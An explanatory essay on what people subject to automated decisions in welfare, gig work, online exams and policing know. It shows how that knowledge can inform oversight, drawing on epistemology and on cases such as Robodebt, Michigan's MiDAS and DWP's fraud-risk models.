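# What people subject to automated decisions know, and how it can inform AI oversight: evidence from welfare, work, exams and policing

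## Four kinds of automated decision and who oversees them

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or influences the official, manager or police officer who makes it. Governments use these systems to choose which benefit claims to check. Companies use them to assign work and set pay, universities to watch students who sit exams at home, and police forces to choose where to patrol and whom to watch. Some systems use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past cases, while others apply a few fixed rules. All of them make mistakes. Oversight means checking, correcting and, if necessary, stopping a system, and overseers usually rely on records kept by the organisation that runs it. The people subject to these decisions also know what the software got wrong in their case and what it took to put right. What can overseers learn from them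 that is not in the records?

The developer builds a system. The deployer is the agency, employer, university or police force that uses it, and its operators are the staff who work with the output, such as the caseworker who opens a flagged claim. Affected people are those the system helps to make decisions about. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) calls them "decision subjects". One organisation can be both developer and deployer. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions, appears to be both, since *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the public record of its fraud-detection model, lists no outside company. A university typically buys its exam software, so the people who know how it works and the people accountable to students work for different employers.

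### How the systems work

Benefits agencies rely on two techniques. The older one, data matching, compares records from two sources and treats a mismatch as a sign of error or fraud. Flanagan's *Can the DWP really check your bank account?* describes a British version that became law in December 2025. The government gives banks a list of indicators, such as savings above £16,000 held by someone who claims Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Each bank searches its own accounts and sends details of customers who meet an indicator to the DWP, which then investigates in its usual way. The search doesn't show why the records disagree. The money might be undeclared savings, or it might belong to a relative.

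The other technique is the risk score, a number computed from past cases that ranks people or places for investigation. Since May 2022 DWP has scored requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable sums that support new claimants until their first payment. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), by Parliament's spending auditor, the National Audit Office, describes the process. The software learns which features were associated with fraud in past claims, then estimates the probability that each new request is fraudulent. Requests above a threshold go to a caseworker, and payment stops until the caseworker responds. The caseworker's decision is then added to the software's training data. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, an investigation by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, puts the number of people scored at around a million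 in a year.

Algorithmic management is the use of software to allocate work, set pay, monitor performance or discipline workers. On a delivery or ride-hailing app, the worker's phone reports location, speed and the response to each job offer, and customers add ratings. The software decides which worker to offer each job and how much to pay. If a worker's rating falls too low, or a pattern of trips looks like cheating, the app can warn the worker or cut off their access. Gig companies call cutting off access "deactivation", and it amounts to dismissal. Related software counts scans per hour in warehouses and keystrokes in offices.

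Online proctoring software monitors exam-takers by camera, microphone or screen and flags behaviour it treats as suspicious. It usually starts by comparing the student's face with an identity card. During the exam it may flag eyes that leave the screen, a second voice, or a face it can no longer detect. A student who reads the questions under her breath can set off the same flag as one with an accomplice in the room. A lecturer or a reviewer at the software company then reviews the flagged moments and decides whether any of them was cheating.

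Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. A place-based system typically divides a city into small areas and ranks them using the times and locations of recorded offences, so that patrols can go to the highest-ranked areas. Police record more crime where they look harder, and those records feed the next forecast. A person-based system scores individuals instead. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an English example. From 2017, Durham's police used a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool.

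### Who checks, and what they see

The deployer's own analysts normally see the most, because they have the scores, the outcomes and whatever personal data the organisation holds. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the advances model, compares how often the model flagged each group with how often those flags were correct. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but flags on the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be flagged as UK nationals, and flags on the two groups were about equally likely to be correct.

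DWP calculated the share of flags that were correct but published only these ratios between groups, so a reader can see that the model performs worse for older claimants but not whether nine flags in ten are right or one in ten. The analysts could test only age among the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions. They could look for fraud that the model missed, because the department also sends caseworkers a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk.

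The EDPS sets four conditions for oversight by human reviewers to work: the reviewer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the system's output, real authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the job. The familiar danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept an answer because a computer produced it. DWP guards against this by not showing caseworkers a risk score or telling them that the model sent the request, and by mixing control cases in with the flagged ones. This seems sensible, but it means that a caseworker who clears the same kind of mistaken flag ten times in a month can't know that one model produced all ten.

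Auditors work at a greater distance, from accounts, internal documents and interviews. Their most useful evidence here is an estimate of how much is wrong. DWP checks a statistical sample of claims for its largest benefits. From this sample, it estimates that 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025-26 was overpaid, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). That is a share of money, so it does not show how many claims were wrong. The labels in such statistics are not neutral either. When people misreport income from other benefits, DWP classes some of the resulting overpayments as "claimant error", even where its own records show that income. The auditor has objected since 2018-19 that these are official errors.

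Regulators can ask for documents that the public never sees, but somebody usually has to alert them first. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, took up concerns about possible nationality discrimination in the handling of advances. It had learned of them from stakeholder reports and independent research, according to *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026). It sought assurances from DWP and closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action. Courts become involved later still, and a judge sees the file of the person who sued and whatever evidence the parties produce, which may cover that case in detail but include little about the thousands like it.

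Legislators depend on what a department is willing to share. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee recommended in January 2025 that DWP share its fairness results. According to the National Audit Office, DWP did so in a private briefing that June and published a detailed assessment for the first time in July. The public gets less information, as DWP's transparency record for the model withholds how often the department uses it, how it is built and what data went into it, on the grounds that disclosure would help fraudsters. That argument has some merit, but withholding these details leaves claimants with little information. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue more generally that most efforts to explain AI systems are too technical for lay people, cover only the inside of the model, and give those affected no way to change anything.

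### Why most flags can be wrong

A false positive is a person or event that a system wrongly flags. The number of false positives depends on the system's accuracy and on the base rate, which is the share of cases that actually have the problem the system is meant to detect.

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 300 are wrong. Its tool flags 70% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones.

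| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 210 | 970 | 1,180 |
| Not flagged | 90 | 8,730 | 8,820 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 1,180 claims and is right about 210 of them, so the chance that a flagged claim is wrong is 210 ÷ 1,180, or about 18%. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (0.03 here), c the share of wrong claims that the tool catches (0.7) and f the share of correct claims that it flags (0.1). The correct claims are so numerous that a tenth of them outweighs most of the wrong ones. Catching more wrong claims barely helps: a tool that caught all 300 would still be right in only 24% of its flags. Cutting the mistaken flags from 10% of correct claims to 1% would raise the figure to 68%. So would a different population, or nearly so. If 2,000 of the 10,000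 claims were wrong, the original tool would be right 64% of the time with no change to its software.

The same tool can look impressive when compared with random checks. A random check would find an error in 3% of claims, while 18% of the tool's flags are right, which makes it nearly six times better than chance. DWP reports its advances model's performance this way, as 2.9 times more effective than a comparison sample. Most of that model's flags would be right only if more than about 17% of the requests in the sample were fraudulent. DWP estimated that fraud and error on advances in 2024-25 came to between zero and £60 million of the £800 million paid, or at most 7.5%. The comparison is loose, because the estimate measures money rather than requests and covers advances that got past the department's checks, and the sample is not a simple random sample. Still, it suggests that most of the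 model's flags are probably false alarms.

DWP's much larger programme of Targeted Case Reviews, which re-examines existing Universal Credit claims, gives a firmer figure. The National Audit Office found that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect. The figure in the department's random sample was 24%, but that sample counted errors as small as 10p, while the reviews looked for bigger ones. Every claimant reviewed, including the four in five whose claims were correct, had to produce evidence within two weeks or risk having their payments suspended, and then answer questions by telephone. So far the department has chosen claims by simple rules or at random. In November 2026 IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing a machine learning model to choose them.

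The invented agency's dashboard might show one large number, 210, for "fraud found". That overstates the fraud, since some of the 210 will be honest mistakes. It also leaves out the 970 people with correct claims. Some may have waited a day for their money, and others may have missed rent while they looked for a document, or dropped the claim. Real agencies tend to use the same kind of number. DWP's main measure of its counter-fraud work is estimated savings. For the advances model, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports about 7,000 rejected requests and less than £5 million saved over three years, figures that belong in the top left cell of the table. *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026) argues that the incentives are skewed the same way, because the state gains when an accusation is right and the accused person bears the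 harm when it is wrong.

For requests that the model flagged and a caseworker then approved, DWP records only the length of the delay, which had a median of one day. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and a payment date doesn't show what the claimant had to do in the meantime.

DWP counts a flag as correct when the caseworker refuses the payment, so the 210 may include legitimate requests. A caseworker might refuse one because the claimant could not find the right paper in time, and the software may then be trained on that mistake. Often only the claimant is in a position to know that the refusal was wrong. She cannot know how many others were wrongly refused, and she cannot help find the 90 wrong claims that the tool missed, which requires random checks. Mistakes are even harder to establish with the other kinds of system. A student can seldom prove that she was only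 looking out of the window, and if a man whom the police rated high risk stays out of trouble under supervision, nobody learns whether the rating was mistaken.

In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked DWP for information close to that in the top row of the table. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), he asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The minister replied that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The advances model sends requests to a caseworker for review, so the reply could be accurate without covering that model. The rest of the answer gave a savings target of £14.6 billion but no count of claims.

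## Why people subject to a system may know things its makers do not

Long before agencies automated their checks, scholars argued that people subject to a decision know things the decision-maker doesn't. They wrote about planned economies, forests, sheep farms and clinical trials, and they disagreed about what kind of knowledge these people have and how far to trust it.

### Local knowledge and central records

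The economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but pointed out that practically everyone has some "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" that others lack, such as knowing that a machine stands idle or that a ship is about to sail half empty. He argued that this knowledge can't reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and those details may matter a great deal to a particular decision.

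Data matching lumps cases together in the same way, and often only the claimant knows whose savings the bank has found.

A delivery app now collects far more detail than any planner could when Hayek wrote in 1945, which weakens his claim about statistics but doesn't refute it. The app can show that a rider stood outside a block of flats for nine minutes, but it can't show that the lift was broken unless somebody thought to ask. His remedy is harder to apply. He wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who would learn what he needed to know about the rest of the economy from market prices. A claimant can't decide her own claim, and a benefits agency can't learn from prices that its checks are going wrong. The agency has to use complaints, appeals and interviews to turn particular circumstances into something a distant office can use, which Hayek thought very difficult.

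In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how officials lose such knowledge. He explains that states simplify a society to make it "legible", so that an official who is a stranger there can identify, count and tax what he finds. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony measured a forest by the timber it would yield, leaving out the fodder, kindling and medicines that local people took from it. They then planted single species in straight rows, which were easier to count. Yields held up for nearly a century, then fell steeply because the soil was exhausted. The French state taxed doors and windows as a quick guide to the size of a house. Peasants then built houses with as few openings as possible, and their health suffered for generations.

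Scott doesn't treat simplification as a mistake in itself, since an agency can't pay a disability benefit without deciding who counts as disabled. He thinks large companies simplify at least as drastically as states do, because for them simplification has to be profitable. Reamer (2024) observes in *Markets and Metis* that Scott and Hayek both object to central planning mainly because of the knowledge it loses.

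In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for the practical skill that formal rules leave out. A ship's captain hands over to a local pilot at the harbour mouth because the pilot knows the currents and sandbars of that one port. In a long dispute at the equipment maker Caterpillar, workers protested by following the engineers' procedures exactly, knowing that this would slow the work and lower its quality. Normal production had depended on quicker methods that the workers had devised themselves.

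People acquire mētis by trying things and seeing the results, so those subject to automated decisions are likely to differ a good deal in how much of it they have. A delivery rider may receive dozens of offers in a day and can see what happens when she declines one. Someone who requests a Universal Credit advance might do so just once. A man whom the police have scored may never find out that he has a score. The rider is therefore likely to know something about how the system behaves, the claimant to give a clear account of a single event, and the man to know almost nothing about his score.

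As Levy (2010) points out in *Letters to the Editor*, however, Scott's planners reshape society to make it easier to know, and they often learn much of what they need for their administrative purposes. Online proctoring is a good example. The university can tell students to sit alone in a bare room facing a camera, which hides much of the variation between their homes. The university may lose very little by not knowing about those homes, but a student who shares a bedroom has to find somewhere else to sit the exam.

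### Farmers and patients who corrected scientists

In 1986 the Chernobyl nuclear accident sent radioactive caesium over the hills of northern England. Scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks, then extended the ban indefinitely. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed hill farmers in Cumbria about the advice they had received. According to Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium. The hills have acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so plants took it up again and the sheep kept eating it.

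The scientists also tested whether bentonite, a mineral, would bind the caesium. They spread it on the ground at different concentrations and fenced sheep into the plots. The farmers objected that their sheep were used to roaming over open fells and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, then quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given. The farmers could find this fault without knowing any radiochemistry because they knew how their animals behaved.

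Steven Epstein's history *Impure Science* (1996) describes how some American AIDS activists taught themselves virology and statistics in the 1980s, and then argued with researchers about the design of drug trials. Researchers wanted a clean comparison between a drug and a placebo. Patients who feared dying on the placebo shared their pills, had chemists test them, or secretly took other medicines. The activists knew about this and could explain why patients did it. They argued that trials would produce more reliable results if the rules let more patients enrol and take other treatments, because people would then follow the rules. The activists eventually won seats on the committees that ran the government's trials.

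People can have useful knowledge and still fail to get officials to accept it. The farmers were right about the fences, but nobody acted on what they knew. The activists got a hearing partly because they had learned to speak as scientists do, which took time and education that many patients lacked.

### Standpoint theory

Hayek and Scott tie knowledge to a place or a trade, while standpoint theory ties it to power. Feminist scholars developed the theory in the 1970s and 1980s, partly from Marx's idea that workers can understand a class society better than their employers. It contains two claims that people often treat as one.

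One claim is that social position shapes what a person is likely to know. People who depend on someone powerful have good reason to study that person, who has less reason to study them. In *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986), the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described Black women who worked as servants in white American households. They observed their employers' families closely without ever belonging to them, and saw things the families preferred not to see. Collins argued that Black women in sociology departments were in a similar position.

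The other claim is that people have to achieve a standpoint, usually by comparing experiences and working out what lies behind them. A standpoint is a critical understanding of how one's social position arose and how it affects what one sees. In *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), the philosopher Alison Wylie distinguishes this from the social position itself. She also rejects two ideas that critics often attribute to the theory: that all members of a group see the world alike, and that those who are worse off automatically know better. In her view, we have to look at the evidence to tell whether a position helps someone understand a particular subject.

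Sandra Harding, another philosopher, applied this idea to research. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1992), she argued that researchers should start from the lives of marginalised people, taking their questions from the problems those lives reveal. She also argued that researchers should examine their own assumptions as strictly as they examine the evidence, which she called "strong objectivity". They don't have to belong to the group they start from or accept everything its members tell them.

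A rider whose earnings fall after she turns down several jobs may blame a quiet week or her own slowness. If she and twenty other riders compare notes, they may find that earnings tend to fall after refusals, and begin to ask why supposedly self-employed people lose income for refusing work. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a real case on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks that deliberately kept workers from sharing information about their jobs. Outside researchers built Turkopticon, a tool that exposed how the people commissioning the work behaved and helped workers act together for better jobs. An overseer who questions riders in isolation will hear that their earnings fell, but may not hear their explanation until they have talked to each other.

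### Epistemic injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker distinguished two ways in which people can be wronged as knowers. One of them, testimonial injustice, occurs when a listener gives someone's word less credit than it deserves because of prejudice about, say, ethnicity or gender. An example is a caseworker who doubts a claimant's explanation because of her accent. If he also leaves her explanation out of the file, a later reader will find no sign that anyone disagreed.

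*Epistemic injustice and data science technologies* (2022) argues that data science can also lower people's credibility as sources of testimony, though it accepts that not every such loss is unjust. The invented benefits agency in the previous section shows where the line between just and unjust losses might fall. A flag there raised the chance that a claim was wrong from 3% to 18%, which gave the caseworker a fair reason to look again. But a caseworker who disbelieved everyone flagged would be wrong about most of them.

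Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people can't understand an important part of their experience or explain it to others, because society lacks the concepts they need and has excluded them from developing those concepts. Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, an American woman who was sexually harassed before the term "sexual harassment" existed. She came to understand what had happened to her through Lin Farley, who ran a seminar at Cornell University where women compared their experiences of unwanted advances. Farley and her students coined the term.

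Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* (2025), ask what happens when such comparisons become difficult. Profiling software infers things about a person from her data and then shows her personalised results. She doesn't see what it shows anyone else. Milano and Prunkl call this isolation "epistemic fragmentation", and they trace its effects through three stages:

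- **Formation:** people who can't compare cases may never notice a pattern, so nobody gives it a name.
- **Uptake:** those affected may have a name for the problem, but the company or agency continues to use its own categories.
- **Application:** everyone knows the concept, but the person can't tell that it applies to her. A woman who sees only adverts for low-paid jobs knows what sex discrimination is, and has no way to discover that men see better ones.

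An explanation from the deployer may make the last problem worse. A rejected job applicant might accept that she lacked some qualification, when the qualification was a proxy for her sex or ethnicity and a statistical comparison would have shown this.

Milano and Prunkl limit their argument to online personalisation, and it applies better to some of the four kinds of system here than to others. It fits gig work closely, since a rider doesn't see what the app offered the rider beside her. It also fits predictive policing, because people may not know that the police have scored them. Benefit claimants may not know that software selected them, but they know that they are claimants and can meet others through advice charities and online forums. Students are the least isolated, because a whole class sits the same exam and can discuss it afterwards.

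Fricker's definition may be too narrow for some of these cases. It covers only people who can't make themselves understood because society has marginalised a group they belong to. Clanchy (2023), in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, objects that this condition excludes one of Fricker's own central examples, from Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*. The objection matters for automated systems because, as Milano and Prunkl point out, software often sorts people into categories that match no familiar social group. People flagged for an odd combination of rent, postcode and payment date share a problem but have no common identity and no organisation to speak for them.

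### What affected people can and cannot know

These theories, put together, suggest five things that an affected person is well placed to know.

| Subject | What she can know | What she can't see alone |
|---|---|---|
| Facts of her own case | Whose money is in the account, or why she looked away from the screen | Whether the system made the same mistake with others |
| The process at her end | What the letter asked for, and whether anyone answered the phone | What staff did with her reply |
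| Costs | Missed rent, unpaid hours, a dropped claim | The total across everyone affected |
| Changes in behaviour | That she now accepts unsafe jobs to protect her rating | How many others do the same |
| Whether the purpose is acceptable | What she would put up with, and for what reason | Whether most people in her position agree |

Most of what she can say on the first three subjects can be checked against bank statements, letters and call logs. Changes in behaviour leave fewer traces, because an agency keeps no record of a person who decided not to apply. *Experiences of Digitized Valuation* (Lee, Mennicken and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that people adjust to, contest and resist the systems that rate them. These responses can mislead a deployer, as the window tax misled the French state, because the data record the adjusted behaviour as if it were normal.

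Unlike the other questions, the question of purpose requires a judgement. A student might accept that proctoring software is accurate and still object to a stranger watching her bedroom, and no error rate can show that she is mistaken.

One person can't work out the system's error rate, because that requires counting correct and incorrect decisions, including the ones nobody complained about. Comparing groups is even harder. Suppose a system flags 2% of younger claimants and 5.6% of older ones, which matches the 2.8-fold gap DWP found between two age groups in its advances model. If 30 people from each group met and counted their flags, they would expect about 0.6 among the younger people (30 × 0.02) and 1.7 among the older (30 × 0.056). In about 36% of such meetings, chance alone would leave the older group with no more flags than the younger, so sixty people who compared their experiences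 honestly could easily miss a large disparity.

A person subject to a system also can't see why the model flagged her. A student who was whispering when exam software flagged her may blame the whispering, when the cause was poor light on her face. Even with a full record of what happened to her, she couldn't tell which of the two caused the flag.

An American healthcare algorithm illustrates how the two kinds of knowledge can complement each other. As Milano and Prunkl recount, it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. It estimated how ill patients were from the past cost of their care, and Black patients had used health services less. Scientists discovered the disparity through routine statistical checks, and the patients hadn't known that an algorithm was involved. But many of those patients would have known how hard it was to get to a doctor, which was why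 cost was such a bad measure of illness. A designer who asked them might have chosen a different measure before anyone ran the statistics.

### How far to trust this knowledge

People subject to hidden systems develop theories about how they work, and many of these theories are wrong. Lee and colleagues mention the common belief that Facebook listens to conversations and shows related adverts. Murray-Rust and colleagues note that AI often behaves very differently from how users expect. Many of the Cumbrian farmers also accused the scientists of conspiring with a government that wanted to undermine hill farming, but according to Wynne, the scientists had applied the wrong soil model without realising it.

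Scott accepts that people with practical knowledge may not ask why something works, which makes them more likely to draw false inferences. He gives the example of Londoners during the plague of 1665, who wrongly blamed vapours for a disease carried by fleas on rats, but often protected themselves by fleeing to the country or shutting themselves indoors. An overseer can therefore consider what a person observed separately from how she explains it. If a worker reports that her pay fell in the week after she refused four jobs, the drop deserves investigation even if she turns out to be wrong that the app is punishing her.

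Even the observation should be treated with some care. Lee and colleagues cite the historian Joan Scott, who warned that what counts as experience is always open to dispute. James Scott calls local knowledge "partisan" because whoever holds it usually cares a great deal about the outcome. For example, a claimant who did commit fraud has a strong reason to say that the flag was a mistake.

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, accept that people without formal qualifications can hold real expertise, but they think that sociologists have given no principled account of where it stops. They reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms, because the people it describes are experts whose knowledge comes from experience and who belong to small specialist groups. By this standard, hill farmers clearly qualify and an adviser who has handled hundreds of stopped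 benefit payments might, but someone whose own payment stopped once does not.

This is a good objection to calling every affected person an expert, but much of what they offer doesn't depend on expertise. A claimant can report the facts of her case, how the process worked at her end and the burdens it placed on her, just as a witness to a road accident can report what she saw without understanding brakes. Expertise matters more when someone claims to know how the system generally behaves, and there it seems right to ask how many cases she has seen. Collins and Evans themselves want to separate expertise from political rights, and a claimant's say on the system's purpose, such as whether the state should search her bank account, comes from being a citizen.

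Hardship gives people a motive to understand a system, but it often takes away the feedback, time and people to compare experiences with that they need to do so. Scott thinks disadvantage itself can make people more perceptive. He imagines two fishermen, one on a river full of fish and the other on a river that barely feeds him, and expects the poorer man to study the fish more closely. But the fisherman sees each day's catch and can consult experienced neighbours, while a claimant may get no explanation, know nobody else whose payment stopped, and be too ashamed to bring it up. Milano and Prunkl note that stigma can stop people from recognising what has happened to them. The philosopher Uma Narayan, in *The Project of Feminist Epistemology* (1989), warned that people who have to live by both their own group's outlook and the dominant one don't necessarily become critical of either, and may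 simply adopt the dominant one.

People who manage to be heard may differ from those who don't. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò criticises the habit of deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present. Who is present depends partly on schooling, money and connections, so the person others defer to may know little about the lives of those who are absent. Epstein noticed something similar among the AIDS activists, whose self-taught experts were mostly educated white men. An agency that holds a panel in English on a weekday afternoon will probably miss the claimants who found its letters hardest to answer.

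Táíwò wants people to spend less effort on deference and more on getting things done. One of his examples is Flint, Michigan, where the city changed its water supply in 2014. Residents complained about brown water and illness, but state officials insisted that the water was safe. Residents could see that something was wrong but couldn't detect lead without testing. They collected samples from their taps, and researchers at Virginia Tech analysed them and found dangerous levels of lead.

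## Testimony in courts and public inquiries: automated benefits decisions

A court or public inquiry can compare a claimant's account with the agency's documents. Witnesses give evidence under oath and can be prosecuted for lying. The agency has to hand over records that it would not give a claimant on request, and lawyers can question officials about what those records mean. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much this process can uncover and how long it can take.

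### Robodebt

From July 2016 Centrelink, the Australian government's benefits service, used software to find people it might have overpaid. The software compared the earnings claimants had reported to Centrelink with those in tax office records. An earlier version of this data matching had found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff had investigated roughly 20,000 of the riskiest. The new system could send 20,000 notices a week with little human involvement, and claimants had to prove that they owed nothing.

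Centrelink calculates benefits by the fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year. If a claimant didn't supply details of her pay, the software divided the total evenly between the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the next 13, earning nothing. The rules in this invented case let her earn A$150 a fortnight before her benefit falls, then reduce it by 50 cents for each dollar above that.

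| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming benefit? | No | Yes |
| Actual earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Correct cut to her benefit | None | None |
| Cut according to the software | None | A$175 |

The software divides A$13,000 by 26 and treats the result, A$500, as her earnings in every fortnight. It then calculates that her benefit should have been lower by (500 − 150) × 0.5 = A$175 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this makes a debt of A$2,275, although she actually owes nothing.

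Her tax record and her report to Centrelink are both accurate. The debt comes entirely from the assumption that she earned the money evenly through the year. The false debt would be larger the more she had earned before losing her job, reaching A$5,525 at A$2,000 a fortnight. The assumption was especially inaccurate for people in casual or seasonal work, who often need benefits between jobs.

A claimant in this position would know that she had no job in the fortnights concerned, but not why Centrelink thought she did, because the notices didn't explain how it had calculated the debt. To disprove the debt, she might need payslips from years earlier, in some cases older than those the tax office asks people to keep.

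Many people complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies. In April 2017 the Ombudsman recommended that the department warn claimants about averaging and help them gather evidence, but didn't call for an end to the scheme. A Senate committee that began an inquiry that year recommended suspending it. The committee noticed a conflict of interest, because the department recovered more money when claimants found it harder to prove their income.

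Tribunals had also found the fault by then. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, decided that an averaged figure could not by itself prove that a claimant owed money. The department didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions made at that level. A claimant could therefore have her own debt set aside while the software kept making the same error for others.

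Deanna Amato challenged her averaged debt in court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. In November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's decision, the government agreed to court orders that the debt was invalid. It scrapped the scheme in May 2020 and promised to refund 470,000 debts, at an estimated cost of A$721 million.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, opened in August 2022, with powers to summon witnesses and demand documents. It soon established that, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department had advised that it didn't comply with the law. Claimants had no way of knowing this. When the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, asked one of the department's lawyers whether officials left unfavourable advice in draft, the lawyer agreed that they did.

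In its July 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism" and found that officials had misled the cabinet about the use of averaging. It also found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. The claimants' complaints were therefore good evidence six years before the commission reported.

Their evidence was weaker on how the debts had affected people. In August 2020 a senator read out letters from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving notices. A month earlier, the former head of the responsible department had denied that the scheme had caused any suicides. A parent's letter can establish that a death followed a notice and describe the son's state of mind, but proving that the notice caused the death is much harder, and counting such deaths would require records from the agency and coroners.

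In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, with only A$112 million in compensation. After the commission reported, lawyers for the claimants reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Sanctions against individuals were lighter. The public service commission fined and demoted several officials but dismissed nobody. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, who was the responsible minister when the government first planned the scheme. It referred nobody for prosecution.

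### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake three years before Australia. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, software that detected suspected fraud and decided whether it had occurred. One of its methods spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, so a person who lost her job halfway through could appear to have claimed benefits while working.

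MiDAS then sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account she had stopped using. If she didn't reply within about ten days, the software could find her guilty of fraud. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times their value, and could take the money from her wages and tax refunds. Many people learned of the accusation only when the agency took their money.

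Legal clinics saw the same story in one client's file after another. A federal lawsuit in 2015, along with pressure from politicians, led the agency to reopen its decisions. It first reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone and found that 93% did not involve fraud. The completed review covered more cases and gave a somewhat lower figure:

| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share that were wrong |
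|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to about 44,000 wrong findings of fraud, or 70% of the total, affecting roughly 40,000 people. Staff involvement seems to have helped, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases. A wrong finding of fraud doesn't mean that the agency had paid the right amount, since some claimants will have made honest mistakes. The figures are easier to believe because the agency was reviewing its own decisions and had good reason to defend them.

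Few of these people quickly received anything more than a refund. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue the state for damages, and the state settled for $20 million later that year.

### Home care in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas visited disabled people and used their own judgement to set how many hours of help each person received at home. The state replaced this with an algorithm that sorted people into groups according to their answers in an assessment, with a fixed number of hours for each group. The change reduced the help given to Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32.

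Dobbs knew that her condition hadn't improved. She also knew what she could no longer do without a carer, such as getting out of bed or going to the toilet. The nurse who assessed her couldn't explain the reduction, and the state's letters to clients didn't explain it either.

Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, began hearing from many people in the same situation. He kept a list of results that made no sense. In one, an assessor had recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because of the amputation. De Liban also found that people whose health was stable received very different scores from one assessment to the next.

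The lawsuits that followed forced the state and its suppliers to explain how the system worked, which exposed two programming faults. The software company had used a version of the algorithm that left out problems related to diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. Dobbs couldn't have found an error in the code from home, and the people who could read the code had no particular reason to check how it treated cerebral palsy until clients with that condition objected.

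The courts ruled on other grounds. In 2016 a federal judge held that Arkansas's letters didn't properly explain the cuts, and in 2018 a state judge barred the algorithm because the state had adopted it without adequate public notice. That emphasis seems right to me, since correcting the code would not have answered the larger complaint. Many clients lost hours of care because the algorithm worked as the state intended, and they objected that nobody could live safely on the hours it allowed.

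### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents told the courts much the same things as Australian claimants, but for years their testimony made no difference. The Netherlands pays an allowance towards childcare, and parents must pay part of the cost themselves. If a parent had not paid her full share or couldn't produce a document, the tax authority often reclaimed the whole year's allowance, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros.

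The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, upheld this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A mother could prove that she had used the childcare and paid nearly all of her share, and still lose, because the court's reading of the law made that evidence irrelevant.

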